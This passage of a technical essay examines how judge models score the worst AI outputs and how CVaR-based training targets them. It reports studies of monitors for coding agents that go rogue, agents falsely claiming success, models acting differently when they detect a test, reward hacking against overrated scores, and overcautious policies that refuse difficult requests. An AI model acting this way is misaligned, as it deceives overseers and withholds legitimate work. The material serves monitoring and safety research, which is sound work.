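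A change of judge is harder to handle. In conformal tail risk control, replacing the machine scorer invalidates the cutoff, and the team has to choose a new one using the existing human ratings. If the raters change their standards, the old cutoff may be too loose or too strict under the new standards, and the team needs new ratings to find out which. Online control adapts to a new machine scorer automatically, but it relies entirely on the harm ratings it receives. If a more lenient judge supplies them, the controller loosens the cutoff and the limit still appears to hold.

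## Whether a low score marks a bad outcome

Apart from conformal tail risk control, which sets its cutoff from human ratings, the limits and alarms above apply to the scores themselves. They protect users only if bad answers get low scores and good answers don't. Judges sometimes score good answers low and bad answers high, and mistakes too rare to affect the average much can still make up most of the tail.

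### False flags outnumber severe outcomes

Suppose a batch of 10,000 outputs contains 20 severe ones. The judge flags 90% of the severe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 18 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged outputs are severe. Most flags are false even though the judge is fairly accurate, because non-severe outputs outnumber severe ones 499 to 1.

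In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge caught 95.4% of the runs in which an agent went rogue and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. If 0.2% of runs were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of its alerts would be correct.

False flags also hide changes. If r is the share of severe outputs that the judge catches, f the share of other outputs that it wrongly flags, and θ the true rate, then the flagged share is

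p = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

In the example, p is 1.18%. If severe outcomes double to 0.4%, p rises only to 1.36%. By a normal approximation, a team that knows the baseline needs about 24,000 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, compared with 4,500 if the judge made no mistakes.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest limits false positives when violations are rare. A language model labels a daily sample of posts, weighted by how often users saw them. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to keep false positives as low as possible while still catching an acceptable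 share of violations.

In principle, a team can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the example, the correction gives 0.178 / 89 = 0.2%, which is the true rate. But a team that estimated f at 1.1% instead of 1% would get 0.09%, less than half the true rate. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a weak judge. In this example the denominator is 0.89, which is large enough, and the instability comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers in the numerator.

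Some apparent false flags turn out to be right. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated a particular false claim. Human reviewers checked 25 answers that the judge had flagged even though they avoided the claim. Of these, 22 contained a different real error, two had been mislabelled, and one was unclear. Dobi and colleagues likewise find that Pinterest's false positives are mostly borderline material. So a false-flag rate measured against a narrow label may be too high. Still, a real error isn't necessarily a severe one, and with only 25 cases, up to about 12% of such flags could still be plain mistakes.

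### Regression to the mean in a worst-k list

An output can be among the k lowest-scoring because it is bad or because the judge happened to grade it harshly that time. The scores in this group are therefore more often too low than too high, and their average usually rises if the judge grades the same outputs again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the outputs' average scores over many gradings follow a bell curve around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and each single grading adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a large batch, the lowest 5% of single grades average 5.69. When the same judge grades the same outputs again, the new grades average 6.16.

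The fresh grades are right on average for the listed outputs, because nobody used them to choose the list. As an estimate of the policy's 5% CVaR, they are slightly too high, since some of the worst outputs were graded too high the first time and missed the list. The true CVaR, computed from long-run average grades, is 5.94. If the grading errors average out to zero for every output, the true CVaR lies between the original average and the fresh one, apart from sampling error. The gap between those two averages shows how much of the tail is grading noise.

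Averaging the old and new grades brings back half the bias, so the estimate should use only the new ones. The same effect will raise scores when a team tests a fix by rerunning only the prompts with the worst results, even if the fix does nothing. Rerunning the old checkpoint on the same prompts shows how much of the rise is not due to the fix.

Regrading takes little work because it covers only the tail. In the flagging example, a second grading of the 118 flagged outputs would confirm about 16 of the 18 severe ones. If the judge's errors were independent between gradings, only one false flag would remain, and 94% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if half of the false flags came from a misreading that the judge repeats, about 50 would remain, and only a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. Correcting a repeated misreading requires a different judge, preferably one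 that makes different mistakes.

### Apollo's comparison of 16 judges

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how much judges differ. Apollo, which studies AI safety, took real sessions with AI coding agents and had a language model insert a failure into each, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. A filter removed implausible results, leaving 2,904 trajectories (records of whole sessions). Sixteen models rated the severity of each from 1 to 10, using a written rubric for the type of failure. Apollo didn't tell them what it had inserted or where.

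Apollo compared the ratings with reference labels from a longer process. In that process, several models scored and corrected each case with information about the inserted failure. The table gives two of Apollo's examples, with each rating subtracted from 11 so that lower scores are worse. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved an access token that is public by design.

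| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 |

If a score of 4 or less marks a severe outcome, the production run counts as severe under three of these six judges' scores, and the harmless token also counts as severe under GPT-5.5's. Apollo picked these examples to illustrate disagreement, and typical errors are smaller. GPT-5.5, the best single judge on this measure, was off by 0.9 points on average, which is still enough to move many outputs across a threshold.

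Judges are more reliable at ranking outputs than at giving them accurate absolute scores. Claude Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference labels. If a judge is too lenient by the same amount everywhere, its worst-k list contains the right outputs, but its count of severe outcomes is too low. A team therefore has to choose a separate threshold for each judge.

Language models also produced the study's reference labels, so a judge can score well by sharing those models' biases, although Apollo adjusted the labeling process until the labels matched Apollo's own view in 99 of 100 hand-checked cases. Only 45 trajectories had the worst possible rating, so the study gives the least evidence about the most severe outcomes. The disagreements between judges are the most solid finding because they don't depend on the reference labels.

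Apollo also found that averaging across different models worked better than running one model repeatedly, which barely improved calibration for most models. Models from the same company often made the same mistakes. The correlation between errors reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A second judge for a worst-k list should therefore come from another company. Since it may be stricter or more lenient overall than the first, it should also grade a random sample of the batch for comparison.

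### A new version of the same judge

Upgrading the judge can change scores as much as switching to another company's model. On the production run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a score three points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team that upgraded the judge between two checkpoints could mistake a drop like this for a change in the policy.

A low quantile is especially sensitive to changes in how the judge grades. In the original batch of 1,000, eighty responses score 6 and the 5% quantile is 6. Suppose a new version of the judge grades the same responses, giving those eighty a 4 and leaving all other scores unchanged. The quantile drops from 6 to 4 and the CVaR from 5.08 to 3.88, while the mean falls by only 0.16. The share of responses that score 4 or less rises from 2% to 10%.

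A team that can't keep the old version of the judge can regrade the saved reference batch with the new one. Any change in that batch's grades comes from the judge, and any further difference at the new checkpoint comes from the policy. The team then has to choose a new threshold, for instance the one that flags the same share of the reference batch as before. Regrading a small fixed set at every checkpoint would also reveal an unannounced change by the provider. When an alert fires at Pinterest, the team relabels the same sample and has experts check the posts that contributed most to the rise.

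### Severe outputs that score well

The low-score tail can include outputs that aren't bad. It can also leave out severe outputs that the judge scores highly, which is more dangerous because nobody reads those outputs.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about possible bugs in 125. The judge's rubric had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed nearly all the notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The gate used none of these categories and failed a conversation only if the software broke or a fixed check failed. A chart of the gate's results would have looked perfect throughout, and if a gate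 never flags anything, the correction formula becomes 0/0. This is one company's product, and connecting the judge to the gate better would have fixed much of the problem.

A judge can also fail to rank important failures below other runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false successes, in which an agent reports finishing a task that it failed. On a customer-service benchmark, the 10% of runs that the strongest judge found most suspicious contained 13% of the false successes (95% interval 8% to 17%). Choosing runs at random would have found about 10%. A small text classifier found 72% with the same number of flags, so the text contained enough information to find most of them.

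Training against a score makes it more likely that severe outputs score high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training moves the policy towards outputs with a high predicted reward, some of which have one only because the reward model overrates them. Training therefore makes low-scoring severe outputs rarer and reinforces high-scoring ones. Suppose 0.18% of outputs are severe and score low before training, and 0.02% are severe and score high. If training cuts the first group to a tenth and makes the second ten times as common, the rate of low-scoring severe outputs falls from 0.18% to 0.018%, but the total rate of severe outputs rises from 0.20% to 0.218%. The judge now catches only 8% of severe outputs, down from 90%. A correction that still assumed 90% would put the total at 0.02%, making the apparent improvement look even more convincing.

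No statistic computed from the scores can show whether a low score marks a bad outcome. If a severely bad answer that scores 8 replaces a good answer that scores 8, the list of scores stays the same, and so does every quantile, CVaR and tail fit computed from it. Telling the two answers apart requires other information, such as a human label, a different judge or a record of what happened afterwards. Some severe outputs may also be missing from the batch, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses this oversight problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and Anthropic has seen it in its own models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

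### Heavy-tailed reward error

The best-known theoretical result on tails and reward models concerns outputs with extremely high scores, at the opposite end of the distribution from CVaR. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the reward as true quality plus an error in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers usually limit the damage from errors with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't work if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

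Suppose the starting policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. If a new policy gives outputs above 100 a total probability of 1% and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by more than one point at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Giving outputs above 10,000 a probability of 0.01% raises the average by about as much, at a divergence of about 0.002. With an exponential tail of e⁻ᵗ, a one-point gain requires a divergence of about 1 at either threshold. A policy can therefore have a very high average reward under a heavy tail while staying almost identical to the starting policy, and if the extreme rewards are all error, its true quality doesn't improve.

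Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Their theorem also can't apply to a judge with a fixed 1-to-10 scale, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. They also prove that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they think independence fails in practice.

They then examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. The distribution was skewed to the left, with a longer lower tail, so a reassuring result for high rewards doesn't carry over to low ones. Zhou points out that they didn't fit a tail distribution or test whether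 their estimates were stable.

Later work has mostly agreed about the shape of reward distributions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to construct heavy tails for their tests. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) do describe heavy-tailed rewards in *Best-of-Tails*, but they mean that many responses score close to the maximum.

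In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined whether the highest-scoring outputs are good. They studied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 64 answers, the chosen one comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in Python programming, where picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs with one reward model, InternLM2-7B, gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking at random.

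Gui and colleagues found that labels showing which answers were correct predicted where selection would fail, but the spread of the top scores did not. They also prove that bell-curve errors, which have light tails, can make selection worse than random if the errors vary most for the worst outputs, so light tails alone are weak evidence that selection is safe. Their main test used candidates from fixed models, and a policy trained against the reward model could do worse. A team can use the same approach for low scores by labelling a sample from each score range and checking whether severe outcomes become more common as scores fall.

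### Dividing human checks

In the example with 10,000 outputs, the 118 flagged ones include 18 severe outcomes and the other 9,882 include two. A random flagged output therefore has a 15% chance of being severe, compared with 0.02% for a random unflagged one. Reading the lowest-scoring outputs is the best way to find failures to fix, and it also shows how many flags are correct, but it doesn't reveal severe outcomes among the unflagged outputs.

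Reading a random sample of the outputs that did not score low shows how often severe outcomes occur among them, though the sample must be large. The table gives 95% upper limits on that rate, assuming the sample contains no severe outcomes.

| Unflagged outputs read | Severe outcomes that could remain hidden | Share the judge may be catching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 295 | as low as 6% |
| 300 | up to 97 | as low as 16% |
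| 1,000 | up to 28 | as low as 39% |
| 3,000 | up to 8 | as low as 68% |

Even reading 3,000 outputs and finding no bad outcomes could not confirm that the judge catches 90% of bad outcomes. A random sample is better for finding common types of failure that the judge misses. With 400 checks, a team could read all 118 flagged outputs and 282 of the others, chosen at random. If the judge were missing a type of failure that affects 1% of the unflagged outputs, the team would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one case. It would have only a 6% chance of finding either of the two hidden outcomes in the example. If the team instead checked only the 400 lowest-scoring outputs, it could miss that type of failure entirely.

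*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used both kinds of check on a classifier that looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. Annotators confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts (77.2%) and found disclosures in six of 361 unflagged posts (1.7%). The second figure is the share of unflagged posts that contain a disclosure, but the paper calls it the false negative rate and concludes that missed disclosures are rare. The false negative rate is the share of all disclosures that the classifier misses, which can be much larger. If there were ten unflagged posts for every flagged one, it would be about 18%.

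Testing a judge on known failures takes less work than random sampling, but it covers only the kinds of failure that people have already found. AISI tested the monitor it used to detect cheating on manually identified examples, and still reported the amount of cheating the monitor found as a lower bound.

For routine monitoring, a team could read the fifty lowest-scoring outputs and fifty random others at each checkpoint. After twenty checkpoints it would have 1,000 random readings, enough to detect hidden failures that occur at an average rate of 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the score is also the training reward, some extra checks should go to the highest-scoring outputs, where overrated answers are concentrated, with the results weighted to correct for the oversampling. The reviewers should not see the judge's scores. Reviewers also make mistakes, and when hidden failures are this rare,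 one wrong label can double the estimate. Pinterest validates its labels against the majority vote of three people, and any severe outcome in the random sample should be checked at least that carefully.

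## The case for training on the worst outcomes

Monitoring finds bad outputs but does not make them rarer. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score, so it does not favour the original batch of 1,000 over the version with the same mean and five times as many severe outcomes. Training on CVaR would favour the original. Supporters of tail-based training argue that a team that cares enough about the tail to measure it should include it in the objective.

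Most of the methods come from simulated games and control tasks, where an episode is one complete run and its return is the total reward. For a chatbot that answers once, the episode is the response and the return is its score.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Training on CVaR requires its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises CVaR fastest. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derived it for policies that influence which outcomes occur. Earlier methods suited problems like investing, where the investor's choices generally don't affect prices.

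Let f(z) be the density of the return and q its α-quantile. Two equations hold for every θ, with both integrals running over returns up to q:

∫ f(z) dz = α

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ z f(z) dz

A small change in θ changes both the density and the quantile. With ∂ for the derivative with respect to θ, the equations give

∫ ∂f(z) dz + f(q) ∂q = 0

∂CVaR(α) = (1/α) × { ∫ z ∂f(z) dz + q f(q) ∂q }

By the first of these, f(q) ∂q equals −∫ ∂f(z) dz. Substituting this into the second leaves

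∂CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ (z − q) ∂f(z) dz

Since ∂f equals f × ∂log f, the result is an average over the tail, which an algorithm can estimate from samples. For a batch of N episodes with returns Rᵢ and estimated quantile q̂, the estimate is

(1/(αN)) × Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) × ∂log π(episode i), over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂

Here log π is the sum of the log-probabilities of the policy's actions in the episode. For a chatbot, these are the log-probabilities of the tokens in its response. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment, because θ affects only the policy's choices.

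The formula subtracts the quantile q because the tail always contains a fraction α of outcomes. If training makes one bad outcome rarer, another with a score of q enters the tail to replace it. When q is 6, replacing a 1 with a 6 gains five points, so the 1 gets a weight of −5. A 4 gets −2, and a 6 gets zero.

In ordinary policy gradients, subtracting a constant from every return reduces noise but doesn't change the average gradient. In the CVaR gradient, leaving out the quantile can reverse the direction of learning. With judge scores from 1 to 10, the worst answers would all have positive weights, so training would make them more common. Tamar and colleagues illustrate the problem with returns that follow a bell curve with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by one point raises CVaR by one point, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction it comes out as 1 − 0.8θ,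 which is about −3 at θ = 5. (The paper prints 1 + 0.8θ, which is a sign error.)

### Three episodes out of 64

At α = 0.05, the tail of a batch of 64 episodes contains 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 episodes. The algorithm rounds up and takes the fourth-lowest return as the quantile. That episode gets a weight of zero, so at most three episodes contribute to the gradient.

| Return | Return − quantile | Share of total weight |
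|---|---|---|
| 12 | −28 | 68% |
| 30 | −10 | 24% |
| 37 | −3 | 7% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

A single episode supplies two thirds of the weight, and the 60 best episodes supply none.

Each weight applies to every action in its episode, including harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot opens half its answers with a greeting, which has no effect on quality. In a quarter of batches, the three lowest-scoring answers either all have a greeting or all lack one, and the update pushes the policy towards the opposite habit. These errors cancel out over many batches. A small learning rate gives them time to cancel but slows learning, while a large one lets individual episodes push the policy in the wrong direction.

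Rare failures also appear in few updates. If 0.2% of answers are severe, 88% of batches of 64 contain none.

At α = 0.05, getting 64 episodes into the tail would take a batch of 1,280. Tamar and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per update when they trained a policy to play Tetris at that level. They rewarded clearing several lines at once much more than clearing them one at a time, which encouraged building deep gaps and waiting for the right piece. Compared with a policy trained the ordinary way, the CVaR policy avoided such gaps and had a lower average return but a higher CVaR. In a second test, at α = 0.01 and with 200 episodes per update, importance sampling made learning more than twice as fast.

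Their proof that the method converges also requires batches that grow without limit, because the estimated quantile is biased in any finite batch. Even then, the method converges only to a local optimum.

### Blindness to success

A larger batch doesn't help when all the episodes in the tail have the same return. Suppose 100 episodes include ten in which an agent never reaches its goal, each with a return of −32. At α = 0.05, the fifth-lowest return is −32, so the five episodes in the tail all get a weight of −32 − (−32) = 0. The other five failures also get zero, and the 90 successes are outside the tail, so the gradient is zero even though the agent usually succeeds.

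*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this blindness to success. The blindness is a property of CVaR itself, not just of the estimate. If the failure rate fell from 10% to 9%, the worst 5% would still average −32. Tamar and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that returns are continuous, so exact ties don't occur.

If a fraction β of the policy's returns share the lowest value, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

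n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this limit is less than one in ten million over a million updates. Increasing N lowers it further, because a larger batch is less likely to contain unusually few failures.

Whole-number judge scores can cause the same problem. In 24% of batches of 64 from the policy in the running example, the four lowest scores are all equal, usually all sixes, and the batch produces no gradient. With a pass-or-fail judge, the gradient is zero whenever at least four of the 64 answers fail.

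Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze with two routes to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses a point for each step, up to a maximum of 32. The short route passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points that averages 32. The short route scores higher on average, but the long one has the better CVaR.

The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned neither route. During training, it took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes were in the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of episodes that reached neither the guard nor the target, which all scored −32.

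### CeSoR: a wider tail and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, makes two changes to the standard algorithm. The first starts α at 1, which is ordinary training on the mean, and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. Early updates therefore include successful episodes. In a run of 250 updates with a target of 0.05, α is about 0.53 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200.

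The second change uses the cross-entropy method to create more episodes with difficult conditions. In the maze, the conditions are the chance of a guard and the average charge.

1. Each batch has 400 episodes. A fifth use the original conditions, and the rest use the current, harder ones.
2. The algorithm selects roughly the worst 20% of the episodes by return. Once the harder conditions produce enough very bad episodes, it selects only those that would be in the worst 5% under the original conditions.
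3. It sets the new chance of a guard and the new average charge to weighted averages over the selected episodes.
4. Importance weights correct the policy update for the oversampling.

Training still includes the original conditions because the conditions that lead to bad outcomes can change as the policy learns. If the quantile were known and an algorithm could sample exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most α times its usual value. That would make up for using only a fraction α of an ordinary batch.

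| Method | Mean return | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Compared with ordinary training, CeSoR lowered average return by two points and raised CVaR by 56. It needed both harder sampling and a gradually falling α. With harder sampling but a fixed α, the agent had the same blindness to success. When α fell gradually without harder sampling, the agent learned the short route and had stopped trying the long one by the time α was small. In theory, the importance weights should cancel the effect of harder sampling on the average gradient. But Greenberg and colleagues keep the weights between 1/5 and 5, so the largest charges can count for more than they should. This may partly explain why the agent learned to avoid the guard.

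Another test of CeSoR used a driving game in which the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The test set α = 0.01, so the tail of a 400-episode batch was four episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other two methods. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than ordinary training, even on CVaR, the measure it optimizes.

The other task was to choose how many servers to run, with demand surging about once every 72 episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than ordinary training's and 17% lower than the standard CVaR gradient's. Its average cost was 7% higher than ordinary training's but 33% lower than that of the standard CVaR gradient, whose policy always ran eight servers. CeSoR's policy usually ran five and added more during surges.

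These results show that a CVaR objective can work when the standard algorithm fails. The reported intervals reflect differences between episodes rather than between repeated training runs, so they don't show how reliably CeSoR learns. CeSoR also requires control over the training conditions. A chatbot developer has some control, for example by including more medication questions, but not when the algorithm learns from whatever requests arrive.

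### Mixture policies

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution often matters only some of the time. On an empty road, a cautious driver and an average driver do much the same thing. Their policy therefore combines two others:

π(action | state) = w(state) × π′(action | state) + (1 − w(state)) × πⁿ(action | state)

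The risk-neutral policy πⁿ maximises the average return. CVaR training adjusts the other policy, π′, and the weight w, which determines how often π′ takes over. The algorithm stores every episode and trains πⁿ on all of them, so good episodes are no longer wasted. A competent πⁿ also reaches the goal more often, which makes the tail less likely to consist entirely of identical failures.

In Luo and colleagues' version of the maze, the short route passes a square with a random reward. The two routes differ mainly in the first move, and after training the mixture weight w was high only near the start. The standard CVaR gradient method had a zero gradient for most of training and never learned a reasonable policy. But Luo and colleagues gave the mixture a ready-made risk-neutral policy in this test, a considerable advantage.

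In the other tests, the mixture learned both parts together. In a lunar landing game, landing on the right added a large random reward that averaged zero. The mixture's average return was comparable to that of ordinary training, but it landed on the left more often. With two simulated walking robots, the standard CVaR gradient left the robot near its starting point, while the mixture learned to walk away from the region with random rewards. The standard CVaR gradient did learn to balance a pendulum cautiously.

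CeSoR did slightly better than the mixture in the driving game, but only CeSoR could control the other car's behaviour. The mixture is easier to use where the developer has no such control. It suits tasks in which the cautious and the average-maximising actions usually agree, and Luo and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. When they fully trained the risk-neutral policy in advance for the lunar lander, the result was less cautious, possibly because that policy had seen few states along the safer path.

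### Quantile gradients

In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles from 0 to α, so improving those quantiles improves CVaR. Quantiles have a practical advantage because an algorithm can learn about them from every step of every episode.

A neural network predicts the quantiles of the future return from each state. After each action, the algorithm adds the reward to a randomly chosen quantile prediction for the next state, then compares the total with the predicted β-quantile for the current state. In the simplest version, the action gets a weight of β if the total is at least as high as the prediction and −(1 − β) if it is lower. At β = 0.05, the weights are +0.05 and −0.95. If the prediction is accurate, 5% of the totals fall below it and the weights average zero. An action whose totals fall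 below the prediction less than 5% of the time gets a positive average weight, so the algorithm also learns from good episodes.

The level β changes during an episode. Suppose the target is a total return of 5 and the first step earns 3. The remaining target is 2, so the algorithm switches to the level whose predicted quantile in the new state is 2.

The full method adds this gradient to the standard CVaR gradient. Luo and Delage tested it with only 20 episodes per update, repeating each experiment ten times. In the maze, α was 0.1, so the tail contained only two episodes. The standard CVaR gradient failed, while the combined method quickly and consistently learned the long route. In the lunar landing game, at α = 0.2, the combined method was the only one to land on the left nearly every time, and it had the highest CVaR. It also balanced a pendulum well while staying out of a region with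 random rewards. The standard CVaR gradient also avoided that region but learned more slowly.

The mixture policy improved only slightly on the standard method in the lunar landing test, and Luo and Delage found it sensitive to its settings in the pendulum test. The closest competitor was return capping, which Mead and colleagues introduced in 2025. This method counts every return above a chosen quantile as equal to that quantile, then maximises the average. It also learned quickly but didn't choose the long route in every run of the maze.

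This is the best evidence so far that CVaR training can work with small batches, although it comes from three tasks that Luo and Delage adapted to make the cautious choice obvious. They haven't proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. As a safeguard, they suggest phasing the updates out, which leaves the standard CVaR gradient and its guarantees. If the tail is still flat by then, learning could stall again.

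### CVaR of the total return and CVaR at each step

Expected total return is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, so the best next action is the one with the highest expected return from that point on, whatever the agent has earned so far. Dynamic programming relies on this when it works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. With CVaR, the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned.

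Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 6 with equal chance. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 12 with equal chance. It aims to maximise the average of the worst half of total returns, so α = 0.5.

| Choice after 0 | Choice after 6 | Possible totals | Mean | 50% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4, 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 9 | 3 |
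| Safe | Gamble | 4 (half the time), 6, 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0, 12, 10 (half the time) | 8 | 5 |

The best policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 6. A policy that ignores the first result can't do better than 4, even if it chooses at random.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, showed how to restore dynamic programming by adding the running return to the state. They start from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, which turns CVaR into an average shortfall below a threshold η. For a fixed η, the agent only has to minimise that average, and all it needs from the past is its remaining distance to the threshold. An outer search then finds the best η.

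In the example, the best threshold is 10. After a 0, the agent needs 10 more points. The safe choice leaves it 6 short, and the gamble leaves it 5 short on average. After a 6, it needs 4 more, so the safe choice leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 2. The CVaR is therefore 10 − (0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 5.

*Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a 2021 survey, traces the idea of adding information to the state back to 1977, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still adds the accumulated cost to the state. The policy-gradient methods above mostly leave the running return out of the policy's input for simplicity, so they may miss the best policy. This omission doesn't matter for a chatbot that gets one score at the end of its answer, because its running return is zero until then, but it could matter for an agent that earns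 rewards throughout a long task.

Another approach applies the risk measure at every step. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives dynamic programming equations for such measures. The algorithm works backwards from the end, replacing each uncertain future with its CVaR and then taking the CVaR of those values one step earlier. It doesn't need to track the running return, but it optimises something different from the CVaR of the total return. In the example above, it always chooses the safe 4, because the worst half of the gamble's results averages 0.

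The step-by-step version is usually much more cautious. Suppose each of ten independent steps earns 1 point with 95% probability and 0 otherwise. The 5% CVaR of the total is 7.75. The 5% CVaR of each single step is 0, so the step-by-step value of the whole task is also 0. The total is actually 0 only if all ten steps fail, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion.

Some algorithms choose the action whose future return has the best CVaR at each step. Luo and colleagues report that Lim and Malik found counterexamples in which this optimizes neither the CVaR of the total return nor the step-by-step CVaR. Anyone comparing results should check which of these objectives each algorithm uses.

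### Lost average return, caution and the tail level

CVaR training can lower average performance, which is the most obvious objection to it. It did so in Tetris, and some loss is unavoidable when the policy with the best CVaR isn't the one with the best mean. The size of the loss varies. In the guarded maze, the standard CVaR gradient lost 36 points of average return because it failed to learn, while CeSoR lost only two.

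A team can also limit the loss by maximising the mean subject to a minimum CVaR. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) develops algorithms for this, and Tamar and colleagues note that their gradient can be used in the same way. If the policy's CVaR is already well above the minimum, training can concentrate on the mean. But the CVaR part of the update is as noisy as before, so a constraint doesn't solve the small-batch problem.

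Training on the worst outcomes can also make a policy too cautious. Policies trained with the standard CVaR gradient kept eight servers running at all times, followed the other car too far behind, and stayed away from both the guard and the target. A chatbot could similarly refuse every difficult request. If all refusals get the same low score, they could also flatten the tail, leaving no gradient to push the policy back toward answering. CeSoR's results suggest that much of this caution comes from poor learning rather than from the objective, since CeSoR achieved a better CVaR with less caution.

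A team also has to choose α, and these papers use values from 0.01 to 0.2 without a general rule. The choice matters less in some tasks than in others. In a simplified version of the guarded maze, the short route earns 10.4 points minus any charge, and the long route always earns 2. The long route has the higher CVaR at every α below about 0.76. When the best policy changes with α, the team has to decide how much average return it would give up for a better tail.

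Bäuerle and Ott suggest fixing the threshold η instead, as an approximation. For a chatbot, η could be the lowest acceptable score, which is easier to explain than a tail level. Training would then reduce the average shortfall below that score. This also avoids the flat-tail problem as long as η is above the shared low score. With ten failures at −32 and a threshold of 0, each failure would get a weight of −32 instead of zero. Return capping works similarly, which probably explains why it could learn in the maze when the standard gradient couldn't. But once every answer reaches the threshold, training stops improving them, so the objective would still need to include the mean.

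A harder objection for language models is that the lowest scores may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged most of the lowest-scoring answers, as in the earlier example, CVaR training gives its largest weights mostly to answers that were not severe. The papers above don't test this, because their simulators calculate the returns exactly.

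## Results of tail-based training in language models

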